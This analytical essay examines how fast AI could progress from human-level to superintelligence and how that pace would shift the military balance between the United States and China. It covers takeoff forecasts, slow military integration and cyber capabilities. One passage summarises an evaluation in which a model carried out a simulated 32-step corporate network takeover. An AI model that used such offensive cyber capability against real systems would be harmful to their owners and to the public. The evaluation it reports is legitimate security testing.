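The published estimates cover different stretches of AI progress. Davidson's earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, a measure that combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. His model's median estimate for this period was three years. The period ends at about the point where the takeoff interval begins.

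AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closer to the interval that matters here. It starts with an automated coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading laboratory. Next comes an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, meaning equal skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. At that stage human researchers are obsolete. The model ends with superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

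Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, ran it with his own assumptions and got a 26 per cent chance that the whole sequence takes less than a year and a 43 per cent chance that it takes less than three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his overall view, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, automated production and possible shifts to research that needs fewer experiments.

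| Estimate | Starts when | Ends when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 100% of them | Median of 3 years |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | AI progress is ten times as fast as today | About 17 months, if *r* holds |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland's overall view) | AI does all of a laboratory's coding | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |

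The AI Futures Project considers runaway progress less likely than Chan and colleagues' central figures imply. In its median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of its simulations. Takeoff can still be quick in the others, because laboratories in the model can keep adding chips.

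Davidson and Houlden use another measure of progress. According to the AI Futures Project, they convert software gains into extra parallel workers and hold computing power fixed. Davidson is also one of Chan's co-authors, so agreement between their approaches is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

Both groups acknowledge that they have little data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the AI Futures Model, doesn't much trust it on when AI will automate coding, and trusts it even less on takeoff speed. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one assumption, about how fast AI becomes able to do longer tasks, moves the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

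Lifland's odds can still illustrate the effect on the military balance. Suppose they applied to a takeoff that starts with human-level AI in 2030, with the usual six-year integration lag and two-year conversion delay. The first shift would then have a 30 per cent chance of coming before 2033 and a 60 per cent chance of coming before 2035. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, it would come in 2035 or 2036, however long superintelligence took. If an automated coder arrives well before human-level AI, as seems likely, the takeoff interval is shorter than Lifland's and the early dates are more likely than calculated here.

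### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now report that AI does a large part of their research work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also says its AI completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI says that nearly every part of the company uses AI, and that agents which write and run code help train, evaluate and secure its future models.

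These are the companies' own measurements, and the share of the work doesn't measure the rate of progress. Making 26 steps instantaneous in the project with 100 steps would speed up the project by only about a third. Code is also easier to count than judgement. GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, still fails some debugging tasks from the company's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

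Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. A single problem with a clear score is a narrow test of research judgement, but working on it is closer to real research than writing code to a specification.

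An effect on the pace of AI progress is harder to find. IFP reports that in Anthropic's own benchmarking, its recent Mythos models are on a new, steeper trend. Independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both results could be right if Mythos was a single large jump, or if the benchmarks weight different skills. Epoch's result is better evidence about the pace of progress because it comes from outside the companies and covers more than one developer's models.

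In a July 2026 analysis, the economist Tom Cunningham and others looked for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress without more people or chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the analysis found that productivity gains had not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems were probably getting close. This fits the other evidence, since a feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself even when AI writes most of the code. A modest further gain in productivity might then make the loop self-sustaining.

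The date of full automation is equally uncertain. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028, while METR's simple model puts 99 per cent automation in about 2032. METR says its model forecasts when such systems will arrive and doesn't cover the takeoff that follows. IFP adds that full automation might only keep the current trend going if better AI researchers just make up for harder problems, which corresponds to an *r* close to 1 in the equation.

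### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could lengthen the takeoff interval, though most models assume that technology determines it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international cooperation. IFP notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly head of Google DeepMind, have all suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

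In the running example, human-level AI arrives in 2030, takeoff lasts one year, and the balance shifts in 2033. If an agreement adds two years to the takeoff, superintelligence arrives in 2033 and the balance shifts in 2035. A third added year would move the shift to 2036 and bring the takeoff interval to the break-even point. Any further delay would postpone only the second shift.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. A two-year pause before human-level AI moves the starting date to 2032, so it delays both routes and, other things being equal, always postpones the first shift by two years. If the pause starts after human-level AI, it delays superintelligence, but armed forces can keep integrating the AI they already have.

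IFP's version of pacing might even help armed forces adopt AI sooner. IFP proposes that companies that cross a danger threshold should move staff and computing power from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. If wider use of AI cut the integration lag from six years to four, armed forces would finish integrating it in 2034. The two-year slowdown would then delay the first shift in the military balance by one year instead of two, and that shift would come from integration.

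IFP says that even a paced form of automated research could move much faster than research does today. A stricter limit might hold software to its current doubling time of four and a half months. In the example with an *r* of 1.4, ten doublings would then take 45 months instead of 17. A forecaster should estimate the probability that companies and rival states would keep to such a limit separately from how fast the technology could advance.

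### Signs of a short or long interval

The most direct sign of a short interval would be software quality doubling faster each time while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. If companies were doubling their computing power, that alone could speed up progress, without any feedback from AI research.

Even this sign could be misleading. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because growth can strengthen or weaken afterwards. How fast progress appears to grow also depends on the scale. Chess programs improve along a roughly straight line on the standard Elo rating, but the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, could in principle rise to infinity while AI still lacked creativity or the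 ability to learn on the job.

Generation times, meaning the time between a model and its successor, are harder to distort, and Ord suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report them. If they fell from months to weeks, a takeoff interval of under a year would become much more plausible. If they stayed at about three months despite full automation, the shortest intervals would look doubtful.

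Chan and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would help show whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck. Evidence that small tests reliably predict the behaviour of the largest models would suggest a shorter interval. Progress on problems whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as long-range planning, would also suggest a shorter interval, because superintelligence requires more than skill at code and mathematics.

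The best evidence for a long interval would be a laboratory that had automated nearly all its research while its models kept improving at the same rate as before in independent tests. Public benchmarks alone would be a poor guide, since companies use new systems internally before they release them. A foreign defence ministry might see only the released models and conclude that nothing had changed.

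Evidence of a trend would also take time to accumulate. With the average exponents, the first three doublings after full automation would take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If an analyst waited for all three before declaring a trend, 10.5 of the 17 months would have passed.

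## When the interval is long and militaries integrate human-level AI

If the takeoff interval lasts ten years, armed forces will spend most of that time working with AI about as able as a good analyst, programmer or staff officer. A defence ministry could run thousands of copies at once, but they would be working in organisations designed around people, paper approvals and old software. The military balance would shift through many separate improvements, some much slower than others.

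### What each task needs besides a model

Militaries have gone furthest in integrating AI into intelligence analysis. The Maven Smart System, American software that searches images and other data for possible targets, has been in development since 2017. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an official who credits computer vision with raising the number of targets that staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and the addition of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, with raising it to 5,000.

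In the first 38 days of the war in Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Maven's processing rate was nearly 15 times as high. Not every listed target is worth striking, but the gap suggests that finding targets no longer limited the campaign much. Steckler adds that the bombing struggled to produce good strategic or operational results. Without more aircraft and munitions, a better model would then help mainly by improving the choice of targets.

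Some intelligence work is also very hard to test. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the think tank CNAS, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez about VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict an American surprise attack. The KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so the agents fed the system bogus reports. Engineers can show recognition software a thousand tanks and count its mistakes, but they have almost no real surprise attacks on which to test a warning system. A ministry could therefore install such a system quickly and still have little reason to trust it.

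Planning software could change how an army is organised. Scharre points out that armies have platoons, companies and battalions largely because one commander can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software might coordinate that many drones. To benefit, an army would have to rewrite its doctrine, the official guidance on how it fights, and decide who approves a machine's plan and who answers for it if it fails. Officers would need practice in rejecting bad plans under pressure. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall between the prototype and trusted use, a stage that requires clean data, clear lines of authority and decisions that others can audit.

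In logistics, AI might predict which parts will fail and send replacements before they do. It would need records to learn from, but an official cited by Steckler says the US Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. The ships would need equipment to record and store the rest. They would also need computers on board to run the AI, because most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Even a perfect forecast of a shortage is of limited use if no factory can make the missing part.

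Cyber operations need the fewest physical changes to use AI. AI can search software for flaws and write code to exploit or patch them. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest, since it already takes place on computers and at machine speed. The remaining obstacles are mostly permissions. An official has to authorise new software before it can run on an American military network. Defenders also have to check that a patch doesn't disable the radar it is meant to protect. Attackers need access to the enemy's network and a political decision to use it.

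Weapons that steer themselves need much more. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says that an average drone pilot in Ukraine hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time and an elite one up to 75 per cent. With AI guidance over the last few hundred metres, a pilot with half an hour's training hits it more than 80 per cent of the time. Steckler reports a similar improvement, citing another source, and says guidance modules cost $300 per drone. Such guidance could matter a great deal to a country with a small army and no reserves.

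These drones still need human pilots, and human-level AI running in a data centre doesn't by itself change that. The best recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models on drones take too long to decide. Armies also lack suitable training data. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate. No army has anything similar for territory it has yet to fight over, where the enemy will set out plywood decoys. Human-level AI could help write the guidance software, but armed forces would still have to test it, train people to use it and find factories to build the drones.

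### How long integration takes

The best official figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), in which the US Congress's auditor reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. GAO expects it to rise further, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates.

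The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology when they joined, which then needed more time. An army that ordered AI-guided aircraft through this route could face the same delay if it ordered them before the guidance worked.

Twelve years is a poor estimate for software alone, since GAO's average covers ships, aircraft and missiles from the start of each programme. Office software can spread much faster. But even changes that need hardly any technology can take a long time. Steckler uses the US Army's fitness test to show how slowly the army makes even modest changes. The army began developing a new test in 2013, piloted it in 2017, adopted it in 2022, ran into further problems, and established a replacement in June 2025.

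Aircraft carriers are a harder case, because navies had to learn a new way of fighting as well as build the ships. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote that China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. The hard part was running the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinating both with the rest of the fleet.

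Maven needed years of development before it processed targets on a large scale, but the last fivefold gain came from adding a language model to the existing platform. Most of the delay seems to come at the beginning, from setting up connections, permissions and data. An army that had done this work before human-level AI arrived might benefit in intelligence analysis within months, while one that hadn't could need most of a decade.

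The six-year integration lag in the running example is therefore plausible but a little optimistic for a force that has to buy new equipment. These cases all describe peacetime or limited wars. Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove most obstacles, because leaders would fund research, shorten reviews and accept failures. But such a war wouldn't quickly supply the drone components that the United States now gets from China, or give units time to learn new tactics before fighting.

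### The American record in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicts that AI will redefine military affairs "over the next decade" and orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy sets up seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and combat simulations. Each had six months to give its first demonstration.

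Many of the orders concern the obstacles that slow integration:

- **Data:** the services had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a request for data from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.
- **Models:** the newest commercial models must reach users within 30 days of public release.
- **Approvals:** a board that meets monthly can waive internal rules that hold up projects, though it can't waive laws.
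- **Doctrine:** each service and combatant command must appoint someone to develop AI and ways of fighting together.

FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, argues that the Pentagon has historically failed at adoption rather than invention. It sees the most promise in a requirement that every service and command choose at least three projects to follow the first seven, because this could spread successful methods beyond a few pilots.

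Deadlines show what the department intends, but forces can meet many of them without fighting any better. The strategy also promises AI models to three million military and civilian staff, which is far easier than changing what those people do in a war. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget didn't follow the strategy. It also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which shows another way progress can stall. Anthropic, whose model had made Maven five times as productive, would not drop its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

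Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple spending on autonomous warfare.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. It would have some of the powers of a separate military service, including control over people, money and purchasing. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each existing service would also set up its own component of the command.

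The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a target date of 1 October 2027, but Congress still has to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Even on schedule, it would open almost 21 months after the AI strategy appeared. Hegseth plans an interim effort that pairs soldiers with entrepreneurs, along with new military careers in autonomy. Those careers may matter more than the command's formal powers, because an army without specialists has nobody to keep a system working after the contractors leave.

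### The Chinese record

Public evidence about China is thinner, and much of it comes from American officials and analysts. According to the Cipher Brief, the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment calls China the most capable competitor in AI. In this account, China is deploying autonomous drones quickly, building swarm tactics into its doctrine and drawing civilian AI companies into military modernisation. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the People's Liberation Army uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to modernise military healthcare, which is a real use but far from commanding a fleet.

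Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. China also makes many of the components in small drones, which would be a large advantage if the military balance comes to depend on mass production.

None of this establishes that China integrates AI faster. The Cipher Brief claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first. But control over a company doesn't produce trained officers or clean data, and the Chinese navy's two decades of work on carriers suggest that a centralised state can also be slow. War on the Rocks reports that many of China's AI data centres stand unused, and quotes the view that Chinese policymakers care far more about near-term, large-scale adoption than about AGI.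 If that view is right, China is preparing for a long interval, regardless of what it has achieved so far.

### The case that adoption matters more than invention

Horowitz develops this argument furthest in his adoption capacity theory, which holds that two kinds of demand determine how quickly a military innovation spreads and whom it helps. The financial demand is the cost per unit, which is usually easier to afford if civilian industry already makes the technology. The organisational demand is how much a force must change what it regards as its main job, and who loses status. Rich countries can often afford an innovation but fail to make the organisational changes it requires.

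Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but the Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that at first it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that carriers could strike on their own. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country acquired railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them, and others then reorganised to copy it.

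RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to competition between the United States and China. It expects a marathon in which each country has to spread AI widely, and it proposes a national strategy for doing so. It criticises the belief that the two are sprinting towards a single AGI breakthrough that will decide the contest within a few years. War on the Rocks calls the marathon view dominant among experts in both countries.

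In the ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government lags, and that China may "get there later, but adopt the upside faster." Ruzic (2026) likewise argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that America's main problem in military AI is institutional rather than technological.

The historical evidence for this argument is weaker where one country has a technology that nobody else can get. Prussia's neighbours, for example, already had railways. Horowitz allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, because they were so destructive that having them mattered a great deal. His 2018 article also deals with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and leaves open whether general AI is decades or centuries away. Human-level AI could do some of the organisational work that his theory treats as scarce, such as planning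 exercises, writing manuals and finding officers' mistakes. It couldn't make admirals give up established weapons such as battleships.

Scharre agrees that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. He calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", and notes that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He expects armies to take several decades to reach a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to take part in decisions.

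Air defence gives him some support. Since at least the 1980s, countries have had systems that can shoot down missiles automatically, but they have seldom used the automated modes in war. Their caution was partly justified, since American Patriot batteries were involved in several attacks on friendly forces in 2003.

But the balance could shift long before Scharre's singularity. A country might gain a clear advantage from faster planning, better maintenance and semi-autonomous drones while people still made every decision to fire. His forecast is evidence against an early war between machines, but much weaker evidence against a shift in the balance within six or ten years of human-level AI.

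### Whether AI would speed up its own adoption

These histories may be a poor guide to human-level AI, because no earlier technology could help an army adopt it. Human-level AI could label data, rewrite old software, draft contracts, run simulated tests and tutor every recruit individually. Open Arsenal, one of the Pentagon's seven projects, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", but it has not yet done so.

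The effect depends on how much of the delay is work that AI can do. Suppose three years of a six-year integration lag go to data, software, contracts and paperwork, and the other three to factories, exercises and moving people into new jobs. If AI does the first kind of work ten times faster, the total lag falls to about 3.3 years. In the running example, the first shift then comes in 2033 instead of 2036. Even if the first kind of work took no time, the lag would be three years.

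AI might shorten the second half too. Robots could build drones, and simulators could replace some exercises. But an army must adopt AI in its purchasing and testing offices before AI can speed up their work, and those offices are as short of data, permissions and trained staff as everyone else, so the acceleration would probably start slowly.

Cutting tests to save time also carries a risk. Hegseth's strategy accepts more risk in exchange for speed, and lists testing and certification among the processes where the department must remove obstacles. Steckler argues that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, because soldiers won't rely on systems they don't trust. If a force skipped three months of tests and then had a fatal accident, the resulting delay could easily be longer than the time it saved.

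### Acting before AGI arrives

Cyber operations offer the strongest reason not to wait for human-level AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first country to use AI well in cyber operations gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country can find and fix flaws in its own systems before an opponent attacks them. It can also get into an opponent's software first, leave hidden code there, and use the threat of that code as a deterrent.

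The advantage is temporary because the other side gets similar tools, which let it find and repair the same flaws and search for the hidden code. A country that starts late may discover that an enemy has been inside its networks for a year. How long the advantage lasts is unclear, and Danzig doesn't claim to know whether AI will ultimately help attackers or defenders more. His argument depends only on moving first being valuable either way.

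Danzig complains that officials excuse their passivity by saying that AGI will change everything. He doubts that a single event will replace everything that came before, and expects AI to advance quickly in some fields and slowly in others. He compares the officials' attitude to the belief, after nuclear weapons appeared, that countries no longer needed such strong conventional forces. Countries found that they still needed those forces for lesser conflicts.

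His co-host in the interview, the former White House official Teddy Collins, points out that a ministry has limited staff, and people who install today's systems can't also prepare for far more powerful ones. Danzig answers that using today's AI is the best preparation because it builds expertise, relationships with AI companies and the ability to absorb later systems. The Maven case fits his answer, since years of work with older AI built a platform that Claude could run on. Software tied closely to a particular model would be a worse investment.

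### Rivals have time to copy and counter

Over a long interval, other countries can watch what works. Horowitz expects technologies with commercial uses to spread quickly, as railways did, while complex, purely military ones such as stealth spread slowly. AI has extensive commercial uses, and a finished algorithm is easy to copy. The organisational changes are harder to copy, but a rival can observe exercises and wars and learn from the pioneer's mistakes.

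Suppose the leading country completes one sixth of its integration each year, and a rival makes each change two years later. After two years, the leader is a third of the way through and the rival has not started. That gap stays the same until the leader finishes in year six, then closes by year eight. The leader never has the full benefit of integrated AI against an opponent with none, so the balance shifts only if a one-third lead is enough to shift it. Katzke and Futerman expect this kind of near-parity from gradual progress.

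A rival can also counter a system without copying it. In Ukraine, both sides jammed the radio links that controlled drones. Pilots responded by guiding drones through fibre-optic cables, and engineers added software that steers a drone over the last stretch after it loses its signal. Both armies also use inflatable decoys, smoke and heat-masking cloaks. US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. An unchanged system that performs very well in its first year may therefore perform much worse in its third.

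When both sides have a technology, it may help neither of them win. Machine guns helped attackers when only they had them, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, they helped create the stalemate of the First World War. Scharre describes something similar in Ukraine, where drones make it hard to gather troops for an assault without being seen. If AI spreads evenly, the balance might shift towards whichever country is defending rather than towards the country with the best AI.

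### Models go out of date before fielding ends

AI still improves a great deal during a long takeoff interval. If developers release a better model every six months, twelve generations will appear during a six-year integration programme. Soldiers could finish learning how one model behaves just as another with different weaknesses replaces it.

Slow testing can cancel out an advantage in invention. Suppose a leading country's army takes nine months to test each model, then starts testing the newest one. A rival's developers are six months behind, but its army takes only three months to test a model. The table shows how far the models each army uses trail the best model in the world.

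| Force | Developers' delay | Testing time | Range for models in use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | None | 9 months | 9–21 months | 15 months |
| Rival | 6 months | 3 months | 9–15 months | 12 months |

The rival's forces use better models on average, even though its developers never catch up. If the leader met Hegseth's 30-day target, the models its forces use would trail by four months on average, and it would regain the advantage. It is unclear whether the leader could meet the target safely. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers must meet both the 30-day rule and binding requirements in the 2026 defence act.

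Hegseth also orders programme managers to use modular designs, so they can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. This should work fairly well for software in an office or headquarters, but it is harder on a small drone, where a better model may need more power, more cooling and a heavier battery.

The problem is worst for large equipment. If a navy orders a ship in 2030 designed around that year's AI, and the ship takes 12 years, the average GAO now reports, it will enter service in 2042. In the running example with a ten-year takeoff, superintelligence becomes usable military power that same year.

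## When superintelligence arrives before integration is complete

In the running example of a one-year takeoff, human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031, when armed forces have completed about one sixth of a six-year integration programme. The design of a warship ordered in 2030 would be out of date before shipbuilders laid the keel. Some writers conclude that the rest of the programme would hardly matter. Whether they are right depends mostly on the conversion delay, which might be days for a cyberattack and many years for a fleet.

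### The case that integration would stop mattering

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thinks a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but a country without superintelligence could not. A state with superintelligence could put billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, to work on weapons. He expects a century of military progress in under a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

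Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops, tanks and guns roughly matched or outnumbered the coalition's. It had also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally want three to five times the defenders' numbers against dug-in troops. The ground war still lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in equipment such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraq could understand all of this equipment, so his argument doesn't depend on weapons that the losing side can't comprehend.

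If he is right, an army that had spent years fitting human-level AI into its staff work and maintenance would be like a better-run Iraqi army. It would be much improved but still fighting with equipment from an earlier era.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" rather than as one more weapon. The possible results it lists include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, next-generation drones, and a "fog of war machine" that hides a state's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. The paper suggests that weapons like these could bring "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence still holds, which is roughly conventional superiority. The paper's "strategic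 monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well, and is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

The paper presents these weapons as possibilities and doesn't say how long any would take to build. One of its tables sorts problems into "tame" ones, which have clear tests of success, and "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and tend to create new difficulties. Designing military drones counts as tame, while securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces around AI count as wicked. Superintelligence would presumably help most with the tame problems, which may not cause most of the delay.

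The Gulf War comparison has a similar weakness. The coalition's lead was in weapons already in service, with trained crews and stocks of ammunition. A state that had had superintelligence for a year would have mainly designs. If military research ran at ten times its normal pace, as a century of progress in a decade implies, 25 years of progress would take two and a half years before production began. That is longer than the two-year conversion delay in the running example.

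A two-year delay therefore requires research that goes much faster than that, a smaller technological gap that still wins wars, or military power that needs very little building. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there would be, but he suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by hacking an enemy's forces to shut them down.

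### Cyber operations

The best public evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The institute, a government body, tested a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it.

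Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

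The model failed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial equipment itself. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version cleared both networks and finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

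These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network and explicit orders to attack. The institute concludes that the model can at least take over small, weakly defended business systems, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

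A simulated company network also supports no radar or fuel depot, so the test can't show whether losing a network would stop an army from fighting, or for how long.

Mythos Preview is far short of superintelligence, so any superintelligence should be able to do at least as much. The conversion delay against poorly protected targets, such as a small port or a parts supplier, could therefore be close to zero. With a one-year takeoff, those attacks would be possible in 2031. Chan and colleagues also use cyberspace as their example of a field where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

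The political scientist Weisiger (2025) is more doubtful in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published alongside a report by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He agrees that AI could most plausibly outdo people by a wide margin in cyber operations. But he points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled an opponent's whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reason to use its full capabilities.

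He adds that AI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation between a critical computer and any outside network. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably did cross one on a USB drive, but such an attack needs a person with access and a lot of preparation. A state that wanted to disable air-gapped systems in 2031 might have to start placing people or equipment years earlier.

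Defenders would use AI too. Chan and colleagues think that in digital domains, attacks and repairs could both happen at AI speed and might keep pace with each other. This would be of little help to a country whose AI is much weaker than its attacker's.

To gain militarily from a cyberattack, an attacker also needs forces ready to exploit it. If the attack blinds an enemy's headquarters for two weeks, only forces that can move within those two weeks can take advantage, and those are the same ships, aircraft and soldiers that the integration programme was meant to improve. Coercion requires less, because a government that could black out a rival's cities might get its way with a threat alone. That would count as a shift in the balance even if no troops moved.

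### Intelligence and command

A superintelligence could advise a president through a single terminal, with almost no integration. It might notice that an ally was wavering or that an enemy was bluffing. Running a battle would require much more, including sensor data, radio links that survive jamming, and units able to act on its orders. A navy that records only a tiny share of the data its ships produce could give a superintelligence no more data than it could give an ordinary model.

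Weisiger doubts that better decisions would help as much as people expect. In war, both sides try to be unpredictable, which limits the advantage of greater intelligence. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to stop it in only one place. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds half the time, however well it reasons.

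Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived its opponents about where the main advance would come, and the plan worked. But if French and British generals had understood it sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He argues that an AI might have found the best available gamble, but it could still have failed.

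The coin toss protects the defender only while the result is secret. An attacker that read the defender's messages, or saw the reserves moving, would win every time without a better strategy. Real generals also have habits, which a superintelligence might learn to predict. Much of its advantage in command would therefore come from better information, and some of that information depends on satellites, drones and access to enemy networks, which a state can't produce by thinking alone.

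Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots, because current systems solve hard problems and still make basic mistakes. That objection is weaker against superintelligence than against the AGI he writes about, but his point about prepared defences applies to both. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. A very good simulation might find the way through with the fewest losses, but he thinks those losses would still be heavy.

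Persuasion could be another quick route to influence. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged access to advanced AI could use it to sway key decision-makers. Weisiger replies that no message would make officials or soldiers act against their core interests, and that fear of AI propaganda could harden resistance. Neither claim has been tested against a superintelligence, so a forecast that relies on persuasion to shift the balance would have very little evidence behind it.

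### New weapons

Forethought gives the most detailed argument that research as a whole would speed up. In its model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that time. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

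That margin has to cover several kinds of friction. One is that research needs laboratories and equipment as well as thought. If thought makes up 70 per cent of research inputs and everything else stays fixed, raising the pace tenfold takes about 3.7 times as much extra thinking as it would if thought were the only input. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking easily covers that.

An objection in a footnote, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, is harder to answer. As the number of researchers grows, they may run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. In a version of the model with this limit, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. Forethought concedes that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

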